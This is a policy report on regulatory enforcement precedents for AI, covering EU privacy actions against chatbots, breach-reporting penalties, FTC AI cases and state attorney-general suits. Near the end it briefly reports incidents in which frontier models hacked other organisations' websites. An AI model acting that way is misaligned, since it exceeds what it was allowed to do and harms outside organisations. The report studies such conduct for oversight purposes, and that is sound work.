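Ireland would have met this deadline in TikTok's children's case, where the draft took a year, but missed it badly in LinkedIn's. A legal deadline may not be enough, though. Austrian law already gives the country's authority six months to decide a case, yet according to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*, three years is not unusual, even for an illegal cookie banner. The new rules also don't shorten court proceedings, which account for much of the time it takes to resolve the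 largest fines.

### Italy and Ireland on AI services

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has shown that it can act quickly on AI. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop using Italians' data. It was particularly worried about children, because the app did not check users' ages and could give children sexual replies.

The next case, against ChatGPT, changed a product faster than any other in this section. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country. OpenAI restored it about a month later with clearer privacy information, an age question and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

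The Garante could act alone because neither company had a main office in the EU, so it had no lead authority to wait for. It took much longer to impose penalties. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Among other things, it alleged that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy, did not verify users' ages and had failed to report the March fault.

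A Rome court suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court considered only one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. The court held that Italy had no right to judge the company because OpenAI had set up a European headquarters in Ireland before the Garante reached its decision. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses that the annulment did not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing. Nobody has ruled on whether its training was lawful.

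The Garante fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in April 2025. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", which leaves out this fine. The argument that succeeded for OpenAI would probably not help Luka, because Luka had no European headquarters to which the case could move.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has taken a different approach to model training. In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' posts at the DPC's request, then went ahead about a year later with changes. In August 2024 the DPC took the social network X to court for using public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and within days X agreed to suspend the practice. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into that training only in April 2025 and was still gathering information at the end of the year.

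So Ireland can also move quickly when it wants a company to stop something. Both countries were slow to reach a formal finding, and Italy's was overturned. The Irish process is less open to challenge over jurisdiction, and it gives other authorities a chance to correct a decision before it reaches a court. But it can also let a company train new models for years before anyone decides whether that is allowed. An AI developer's models may be obsolete within a year, so an early order to stop matters more than a fine at the end.

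### The UK's children's code

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU and added the Age Appropriate Design Code for online services that children are likely to use. The code came into force in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. Under its 15 standards, a service should, for example, give children high privacy settings by default, switch off location tracking, and not nudge them into weakening their protection. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British authority, must take the code into account when deciding whether a company broke data protection law, but breaking the code is not an offence in itself.

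Several companies changed their products in the weeks before the deadline. In July 2021 Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s. In August YouTube made uploads by users aged 13 to 17 private by default and turned off autoplay for them, and TikTok announced it would stop sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. The ICO had not yet imposed a large fine over children's data. Its £12.7 million fine against TikTok came in April 2023 and concerned earlier conduct. TikTok contested the fine for more than three years before agreeing to pay in September 2026 (The News International, *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine*, 2026).

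The timing of the summer changes is hard to explain without the code, though these companies were under other pressure too. American politicians were criticising them, and TikTok had made younger teenagers' accounts private in January 2021, well before the deadline. The code specified particular settings and a date, and anyone could check the result by opening an account as a 14-year-old. The code also calls for companies to put the best interests of the child first when they design a service, but account settings don't show whether they did.

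## Have companies been punished for failing to report incidents?

Incident reporting is central to the new frontier AI laws because authorities can't see most of what happens inside an AI company. Data breach laws have imposed similar reporting duties for more than 20 years. Authorities have punished some companies for reporting late and a few for hiding an incident, but they have seldom challenged a company that decided an incident was too minor to report.

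### What a breach notification law requires

California passed the first American breach notification law in 2002. A business must tell California residents if an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal data, or if the business reasonably believes so. The law covers only certain kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number. At first it set no deadline and only banned "unreasonable delay", but since January 2026 businesses have had 30 days. By 2018 every other state had a similar law.

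Under the GDPR, a company must tell the data protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company must tell them too. It must also record every breach, including those it does not report.

The 72 hours start when the company is reasonably certain that a breach has happened, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Booking.com Fined EUR 475,000 for Failure to Timely Notify Dutch Supervisory Authority* (2021). A company that does not yet know the details can report in phases. As under SB 53, a company can dispute when the 72 hours started.

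### Late reports by Booking.com and Twitter

The Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a data breach late, even though the company had already told its customers and offered to compensate them for any losses. Criminals got 4,109 customers' hotel booking data in December 2018, along with a credit card security code in 97 cases, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. Booking.com learned of the breach on 13 January 2019, told customers on 4 February, and told the authority on 7 February, which was 22 days late (EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach*).

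A bug in Twitter's Android app made private accounts public when their users changed their email addresses. Twitter reported the breach to the Irish authority nearly two weeks after discovering the flaw, according to ITPro's *Twitter fined €450k for breaching GDPR disclosure rules*. The Data Protection Commission (2020) fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting late and for not documenting the breach properly. A court confirmed the fine in October 2021, almost three years after the late report.

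IAPP's *Irish DPC finalizes 450K euro GDPR fine against Twitter* reports that other European authorities wanted Ireland to give more weight to Twitter's security than to its late report. Ireland limited its case to the reporting violation, which it could prove largely from dates and records.

Both fines were tiny for companies of this size, though Booking.com's is larger than about 90% of the 3,059 fines in Enforcement Tracker. The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for late notice, so the authorities could have fined both companies much more.

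Both companies had also reported the breaches themselves. If a company never reports, the authority has no dates to compare, so late reporters are easier to punish than silent ones. A company that has missed the deadline might therefore decide it is safer to say nothing, though Uber's case is the best argument against doing so.

### Uber's hidden breach

The FTC was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach when hackers broke in again in October 2016. Using almost the same method as before, they found login keys in Uber's code and downloaded unencrypted data, including the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. In all, the breach affected about 57 million passengers and drivers.

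Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, had recently testified to the FTC about the company's use of encryption. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), he and his colleagues tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the hack as research under Uber's "bug bounty" programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and they agreed to delete the data. Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that the company's data was encrypted.

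The breach stayed secret for about a year. In the autumn of 2017 Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, discovered what had happened, fired Sullivan and told the public.

In September 2018, Uber agreed to pay $148 million to the 50 states and the District of Columbia (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber*, 2018). The states alleged that Uber broke their laws by failing to promptly notify the people affected by a data breach (Hunton, *Uber Settles with 50 State Attorneys General for $148 Million*). The FTC withdrew the settlement it had already negotiated with Uber and wrote a new one that imposed more reporting duties.

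A jury convicted Sullivan, a former Uber security officer, of two crimes, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. In June 2026, almost ten years after the breach, the Supreme Court refused to review the conviction (MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026)).

Both crimes required more than a failure to report. Sullivan was guilty of obstruction because he had interfered with an FTC investigation that was already open. His other offence, misprision, means concealing a felony committed by someone else, in this case the hackers. If an AI company hid an incident caused by its own model, its managers might not be guilty of either crime. There might be no open investigation to obstruct, and the incident might not involve a felony by any person.

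The hackers behind the breach that Uber failed to report later broke into Lynda.com and tried to ransom its data too, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer of Uber Convicted of Federal Charges*. A prompt report from Uber might have led to their arrest sooner.

### The Health Breach Notification Rule

In 2009 Congress told the FTC to write a rule for companies that hold people's health records but fall outside HIPAA, the federal health privacy law that binds hospitals and insurers. The resulting Health Breach Notification Rule gave companies 60 days to tell the people affected by a breach, and 10 days to tell the FTC if it affected more than 500 people. The FTC did not bring a case under the rule until 2023.

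In 2020 the FTC said it had never had occasion to use the rule because most companies offering personal health records fell under HIPAA. It added that this was changing as people started to use health apps.

The FTC's *Statement of the Commission on Breaches by Health Apps* (2021) then gave the rule a new reading, under which a company causes a breach if it shares health data without the person's permission. The rule defines a breach as the "acquisition" of health data without the person's authorisation, which most people would take to mean hacking. The commissioners approved the statement by three votes to two. Companies that broke the rule faced penalties of up to $43,792 per violation per day, according to SC Magazine's *Health app developers, be warned*.

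The FTC used this reading in February 2023 against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs. It alleged that GoodRx had passed users' health information to Facebook, Google and others without telling the users. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. The FTC added the broader definition to the rule only afterwards, in its *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024).

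The rule's wording was the same in the GoodRx case as in 2009, but the market and the agency's leadership had changed. The new chair, Lina Khan, wanted the FTC to use its "full set of tools", and this rule was appealing because it allowed a civil penalty. Under Section 5 alone, GoodRx's first offence would have brought only an order. The FTC could seek a penalty as well by treating the sharing as a breach that GoodRx had failed to report.

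Similarly, an AI authority that couldn't easily prove a developer's safeguards were inadequate could charge the developer with not reporting what happened when the safeguards failed. An agency might also enforce an AI reporting law that nobody has used for ten years, though this could depend on who runs the agency, as the close vote in 2021 suggests.

### Cruise's incomplete crash report

The nearest AI precedent involves a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

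Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, within one day. Its written report and its 11 October update both left out the dragging, which first appeared in a report on 3 November. Yet NHTSA had had a full video since the day after the crash. Cruise employees had also tried to show the video at a meeting that morning, but technical problems stopped the relevant part from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

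By contrast, Cruise showed officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a video that ended when the car first stopped, according to the department's *Order of Suspension* (2023). The officials learned about the dragging from another government agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October.

Four authorities acted:

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars |
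| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and two years of extra reporting |
| US Attorney in San Francisco | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement to avoid prosecution |

The payments come to about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million Cruise paid the pedestrian, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information (Kachwala and Shepardson, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000.

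The suspension hurt Cruise far more. The DMV imposed it 22 days after the crash, partly because of the car's behaviour and partly because Cruise failed to disclose that behaviour. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country. The DMV could act this fast because Cruise needed a permit to operate. AI developers in the United States do not need a permit to release a model, so an American authority could not punish a misleading incident report in the same way. The EU's AI Office has a more similar power, since it can ask a provider to withdraw a model.

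The case also shows why it helps for several authorities to receive reports about the same incident. Cruise gave them different amounts of information, and the DMV discovered the difference because officials talked to each other.

### Does concealment cost more than lateness?

The cases suggest that it does, but the size of the penalty is a poor measure. Uber paid roughly 250 times as much as Booking.com, but its breach affected nearly 14,000 times as many people. Uber therefore paid about $2.60 per person affected, while Booking.com paid about €116.

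Target is a better comparison for Uber, because state attorneys general settled with both companies over very large breaches. Target paid $18.5 million in 2017 over a breach affecting 41 million people (Cyprus Mail's *Uber to pay $148 million to settle data breach cover-up*), or about 45 cents per person. Uber paid nearly six times as much per person. The two breaches differed in other ways, but Uber's cover-up probably explains much of the gap.

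Cruise is a partial exception. State law capped the utilities commission's penalty for withholding information, so it was about a fifth of Booking.com's fine for reporting late. Cruise and Uber differ from the late reporters in the kind of sanction they faced. Prosecutors brought criminal charges in both cases, and Cruise lost its permit.

SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so a developer that hid an AI incident in California might pay little in civil penalties. Managers who lied to an investigator about it would face the greater risk.

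A fine of tens of millions for a company that reported a few weeks late and hid nothing would be strong evidence against this pattern. So would a case in which an authority proved a deliberate cover-up and issued only a reprimand.

### Incidents that companies decide not to report

In March 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of nearly 500,000 users. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the data and did not tell the public. The Wall Street Journal revealed the exposure in October and reported that Google had withheld the information partly because it feared regulators' scrutiny (Carrier Management (2022)).

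Google may not have broken any notification law. California's law, for example, applies when an unauthorised person has acquired the data, and Google had no sign that anyone had. The main legal challenge came from shareholders, who accused its parent company, Alphabet, of misleading them. Alphabet's market value fell by more than $50 billion after the disclosure, according to Claims Journal's *US Supreme Court Spurns Google Bid to Avoid Shareholder Lawsuit* (2022). Alphabet settled the case in 2024 for $350 million, more than twice what Uber paid the states. Investors can therefore punish a company for a decision that a regulator might have accepted, though mostly when the company is publicly traded.

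Nobody knows how many incidents companies keep to themselves. Uber's breach came out because the company changed its chief executive, and Google's because a newspaper found out. Companies can also leave details out of the incidents they do report. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports, it found four more that lacked necessary details about what its software had done, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. These were low-speed crashes with no severe injuries. NHTSA had received all four reports, but Cruise's own review after the scandal led to the corrections.

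GoodRx is the main exception, because the FTC challenged a company that had not treated its conduct as a reportable breach. But the agency had to reinterpret the rule to do so, and it already objected to the data sharing itself. It would be more telling if an authority inspected a company's list of unreported incidents and penalised it for misjudging one.

The GDPR requires companies to record every breach so that regulators can check whether they reported the ones they should have. Twitter was fined partly for keeping poor records. An AI law could likewise require developers to log the incidents they decide not to report, with their reasons. Without that log, an authority that suspected a developer of setting its reporting threshold too high would first have to find out which incidents had occurred.

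## Which claims about AI has the FTC acted on?

As of early December 2026, the FTC had never publicly charged a frontier developer with breaking its safety framework or a safety pledge. It had brought at least 22 cases involving AI since 2021, mostly against companies that exaggerated what a product could do or how much money it would earn. In October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could eventually lead to its first case about frontier safety.

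### The cases since 2021

This table sorts the cases by main allegation and gives the year the FTC announced each one. Cox Media Group and its two partners count as one case.

| Main allegation | Companies | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| False performance claims | NGL, DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision (2024); accessiBe, Cleo AI, Workado (2025); Cox Media Group (2026) | 8 |
| False earnings claims | Automators AI (2023); Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine (2024); Click Profit, Air AI (2025) | 6 |
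| Misuse of data | Everalbum (2021); WW/Kurbo (2022); Edmodo, Amazon's Alexa, Ring (2023); Avast (2024) | 6 |
| Harm from deployment | Rite Aid (2023); Rytr (2024) | 2 |

AI was almost incidental in many of these cases. Most of the earnings cases involved sellers who promised that AI would help customers run profitable online shops, a new version of an old scam. Cleo AI, which uses AI to decide how much cash to advance to each customer, agreed to pay $17 million for misleading people about the size and timing of the advances. Edmodo and the antivirus company Avast are in the table because their orders covered any models built on the data they had misused.

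Most of the defendants were small, and nearly all sold a finished product for a particular job. Amazon, which owns Alexa and the doorbell camera maker Ring, was the main exception in size, but its cases concerned voice recordings and home videos. None of the 22 cases was about the safety of a general-purpose model.

The FTC came closest to such a case in January 2025, when it referred a complaint about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, to the Department of Justice. According to the FTC's summary of its AI work, the complaint concerned risks and harms to young users. It is not in the table because a referral is not a lawsuit. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, opposed the complaint.

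### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model could accurately classify only academic writing, but Workado's users submitted marketing content. On non-academic text, the tool was right about 53% of the time, little better than chance.

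The FTC didn't need to show how the model worked. Advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim when they make it, so the agency could ask Workado for its evidence and find that the evidence didn't support the figure. The test result strengthened the case, but the lack of supporting evidence would have been enough.

The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). The company must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detection products work, keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report each year for four years. The FTC did not list a payment among these duties. The agency's file number suggests it opened the case by September 2023, so even this simple investigation took at least a year and a half to produce a proposed settlement.

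The proposed order, which was due to last 20 years, also required Workado to publish a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. A similar requirement would suit a frontier developer that had exaggerated its safety test results, because outside researchers could then check the evidence themselves.

A developer that advertised a model as blocking 99% of requests for help with biological weapons would be making the same kind of claim as Workado, and the FTC could test it. This gives developers a perverse incentive to be vague, because precise claims about safeguards are easier to disprove.

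### Evolv, DoNotPay and Cox Media Group

Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools and other venues. The FTC alleged that it had exaggerated how well they distinguished weapons from harmless belongings. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. The 2024 settlement banned unsupported claims about the scanners and let some schools cancel their contracts, but Evolv paid no fine.

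This is the best example of the FTC challenging a claim that an AI product made people safer. Schools had bought the scanners because of that claim, so it was clearly material.

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's, and had employed no lawyers to check it. DoNotPay agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

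Cox Media Group and two marketing firms sold small businesses a service called Active Listening, which they falsely claimed used AI to pick up conversations through phones and smart speakers and target advertising at the people speaking. According to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026), the companies instead bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a markup. The FTC also alleged that they falsely claimed consumers had agreed to the listening.

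The FTC announced the settlements in May 2026 and finalised them in August. MyChesCo's *FTC Finalizes $930,000 Settlement Over ‘Active Listening’ Claims* reports that Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The money will compensate Cox's customers, and the orders last 20 years.

All four companies had made specific claims to customers about what they were selling. The FTC could check each claim against a test, the company's own records or the service it had delivered.

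### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The Rite Aid case is closer to the concerns of AI safety because the FTC challenged how the company used an AI system, rather than what it claimed about the system. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. When the system reported a match, staff might follow or search the customer, or call the police.

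The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to be wrong about women and people of colour. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had put poor-quality photographs in the database and had not tracked the errors. The FTC treated this as an unfair practice because shoppers had been humiliated and could not have avoided the harm. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years.

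An AI developer could face a case like the one against Rite Aid if it released a model without testing it and the model then harmed its users. But the case is a weak precedent for acting against a model that has not yet harmed anyone, because Rite Aid's system had already harmed identifiable customers over eight years.

### How an order to delete a model works

Since Everalbum, the FTC has sometimes ordered a company to delete its AI models along with the data it misused. The FTC reasons that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use, and that a model keeps much of the data's value after the company erases the original files. The FTC had tried this in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy in the Facebook scandal, but that company had already collapsed.

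The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum also used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The 2021 settlement included no fine, but Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos, and swear that it had done so.

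In 2022, the FTC required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from children's data. WW had offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight, allegedly without proper parental consent. Later orders against Edmodo, Ring, Rite Aid and Avast included similar terms. All of these companies settled, so no court has decided how far the FTC can take this remedy.

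Developers cannot easily avoid deleting a finished model by removing the offending data from it. Robinson, Graeden and colleagues explain in *Consumer protection in the age of AI* that training "bakes" the data into the model, so a company that wanted to keep the model would have to prove that it no longer retained the data. They think the FTC is unlikely to accept such proof soon. They also argue that losing its model hurt Rite Aid more than a fine would have. That may be too strong, because Rite Aid had obtained the technology from outside suppliers and had stopped using it three years earlier.

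The argument is much stronger for a frontier developer. Suppose a company spent $500 million training a model and 0.1% of the training data was unlawful. A penalty proportional to the unlawful data would be $500,000, but an order to delete the model would destroy the $500 million investment. At the 2025 maximum of $53,088 per violation, the FTC would have to prove more than 9,400 violations to obtain a $500 million penalty. Deletion could also interrupt the business of every customer who had built a product on the model.

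Because deletion is so severe, the FTC could be reluctant to ask for it, and a developer would probably fight the order in court. If an order arrives after the developer has retired the model, the developer will lose little unless the order also covers newer models derived from the old one.

Deletion is also a remedy for the misuse of data, which most AI safety commitments don't address. A developer that trained a model on lawful data and then skipped its safety tests would not have obtained the model by breaking its commitment. The FTC could seek a ban on using the model, as it did with Rite Aid's system, but it would have to justify the ban by the harm the model caused.

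### Rytr and the companion chatbot inquiry

Ferguson set out his approach to AI in September 2024, before he became chairman. As the former FTC official Laura Kim notes, he called comprehensive regulation foolish at such an early stage and wanted the FTC to enforce existing laws when conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not." His votes have mostly matched this. He supported the DoNotPay case as a commissioner, and the FTC completed the Workado and Cox cases while he was chairman.

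The Rytr case shows where Ferguson differs from his predecessors. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the tool made fake reviews easy to create because it invented details the user had not supplied. Ferguson dissented, arguing that the tool also had lawful uses and that the agency was blaming its maker for what customers might do with it. In July 2025, the White House told the FTC to reconsider orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC reopened the Rytr order that December and set it aside, about a year after making it final.

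The reversal matters for AI safety because safety frameworks mostly address misuse by customers. If the FTC will not hold the maker of a review generator responsible for fake reviews, it will probably not sue a model developer because a criminal could use the model to write malware. To sue, it would need a false statement by the developer or harm the developer itself caused.

The FTC has made an exception to this restraint where children are concerned. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's owner and xAI, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

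The inquiry does not appear to have led to a public report or a case. The delay is not unusual, since a similar FTC study of social media and video streaming began in December 2020 and took almost four years to produce a report. An inquiry can still influence companies before it ends, because they have to describe their testing in writing and may be embarrassed by what they have to report.

### The July 2026 statement on "suppression of accuracy"

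In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter an AI model's truthful outputs. The deadline was 90 days, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026). The FTC published its draft on 1 July 2026, at least three months late, after a 2–0 vote.

The FTC's argument has three steps:

1. AI companies market their systems as giving the best answer they can within technical and resource limits, so consumers expect accuracy.
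2. A company that secretly steers a system towards another goal frustrates that expectation, which can be deception under Section 5.
3. A state law that forces a company to do this conflicts with Section 5, so federal law overrides it to the extent of the conflict.

The FTC's example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it thinks could push companies to distort outputs to avoid liability for "disparate impact", where a rule applied equally to everyone disadvantages a protected group in practice. The agency does not object to ordinary mistakes. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes deliberate steering from "hallucinations", which result from technical limits. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its other goals repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously,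 according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026).

The first two steps have some appeal. If a company advertised a neutral assistant and secretly trained it to favour one political party, users could reasonably feel cheated. The FTC also argues that developers need one national framework instead of 50 state ones.

Critics object to almost every part of the FTC's AI policy proposal. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) points out that the FTC identified no false advertisements or deceived consumers. It also argues that shaping a model's answers is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. The FTC similarly declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" in 2004 because it would have had to judge the news itself. Noble and Tsukayama's *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy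 Proposal* (2026) summarises EFF's related objection as a refusal to let the government become the arbiter of truth.

The technical objections seem even stronger. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Developers shape a model's behaviour throughout training, so there is no original, unsteered version to measure a distortion against. The National Consumer Law Center adds that correcting a bias does not necessarily make a system less accurate. For example, a hiring model that underrates qualified women becomes more accurate when its developer corrects that bias.

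The theory could also affect safety training. A developer that trains a model to refuse questions about making pathogens is putting another goal ahead of a full answer. The developer would probably be safe from FTC action if it had told users about the refusals, but might not be if it secretly made the model give vague or incomplete answers. The FTC could also use this reasoning to support safety, by arguing that a developer deceives users who expect an honest assistant if it knows the assistant misleads them.

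The public had until 31 July to comment, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the proposal as still under consultation. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads the law, and a court would decide whether Section 5 overrides Colorado's Act.

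### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC first investigated OpenAI in July 2023. It asked for records about whether the company had mishandled personal data or harmed people, such as by ChatGPT making false statements about them. It also asked about a bug that had exposed users' conversations in March 2023. The agency's summary of its AI work up to January 2025 includes no case against OpenAI, and no charges from the inquiry have become public since. The FTC may have closed the inquiry quietly or moved parts of it into a newer one.

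*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a second investigation began in the summer of 2026. The FTC confirmed it on 30 September, one day after the companies signed the White House accord. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. An outside tester could be a valuable witness because it may have results that contradict what a developer told the public.

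On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands of more than 50 pages each, according to a person who spoke to Axios. The agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also plans to make senior executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

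The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is at least considering a deception case, in which it would compare the companies' public claims with their internal records. Unfairness would be harder to prove from the recent incidents alone, because the FTC would need to show substantial injury to consumers. Consumers can include small businesses, but the most obvious victims were other organisations whose websites the models hacked.

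Ferguson has reasons to pursue the case. He has argued that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, and in September he doubted that AI companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But an investigation that took as long as Workado's would not produce charges until about the start of 2028. State attorneys general have moved faster. Eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its demands.

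## Why do state attorneys general lead on chatbots and children?

By the end of October 2026, at least eleven states had sued an AI company over harm to people who used its chatbot. The FTC had brought no such suit, although its inquiry into companion chatbots was more than a year old. State attorneys general have stronger legal tools than the FTC for this kind of case, and most of them are elected, which gives them a reason to respond to voters.

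### Powers the FTC lacks

Many state consumer protection laws allow a civil penalty for a first breach, but Section 5 normally does not. The maximum is $5,000 per violation in New Mexico and, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, $10,000 in Florida.

These sums look small, but they add up if a court counts every misled user as a violation. The Journal reported that when a large group of states sued Meta, the company told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely, if not impossible. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Reuters estimate of $200 billion, still about as much as Meta's entire revenue for 2025. A company facing that much uncertainty has a good reason to settle.

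Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and an official who needs votes will probably prefer a case about a child's suicide to one about an unpublished risk assessment. Six of the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 were due to elect an attorney general less than three weeks later. Politics can't be the whole explanation, because some of these states had started much earlier. *Kobach Confronts Big Tech's AI Companion Chatbots* (Kansas Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a December 2025 letter in which Kansas threatened AI developers with civil and criminal liability.

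Attorneys general also work together, which spreads the cost. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several joint letters, including one from 44 attorneys general in August 2025 about chatbots' sexualised conversations with minors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that by June 2026 a coalition had moved from letters to demanding information from OpenAI. New York leads that investigation, which involves 42 states, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

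A small office can also hire a private law firm for a share of whatever the case recovers, so it pays little if it loses. In April 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's Office asked permission to do this for an investigation of OpenAI (*Retention of Special Counsel*, 2026). The office wrote that the claims were "novel and complex", that no court had yet decided them, and that the work would take extensive resources. Iowa sued less than six months later.

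This arrangement partly solves the staffing problem that limited the FTC to about two COPPA cases a year. But a firm that earns a share of the money will look for a rich defendant and many victims, so it has little financial reason to pursue a case over a skipped safety test that hurt nobody.

### The tobacco and opioid cases

States developed this method against cigarette makers. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and other states followed, many with private lawyers working for a share of the proceeds. Individual smokers had usually lost in court because juries blamed them for choosing to smoke. The states avoided this problem by suing over their own costs. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using cartoons and most billboards in their advertising.

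In the opioid cases, states made wider use of public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community. Drug makers, distributors and pharmacies agreed to pay more than $50 billion. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the trial judge had stretched nuisance law too far.

Some of the lawyers from the tobacco and opioid litigation now work on technology cases. For its case against Meta, New Mexico hired Motley Rice, whose founders had represented states against the tobacco industry. Kentucky's outside firm in the Character.AI case helped lead the opioid and social media litigation.

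### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. Its investigators had set up decoy accounts posing as children 14 and younger, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Hit With $375 Million Verdict in New Mexico Child Safety Case*. The state claimed that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children and that the platforms were a public nuisance.

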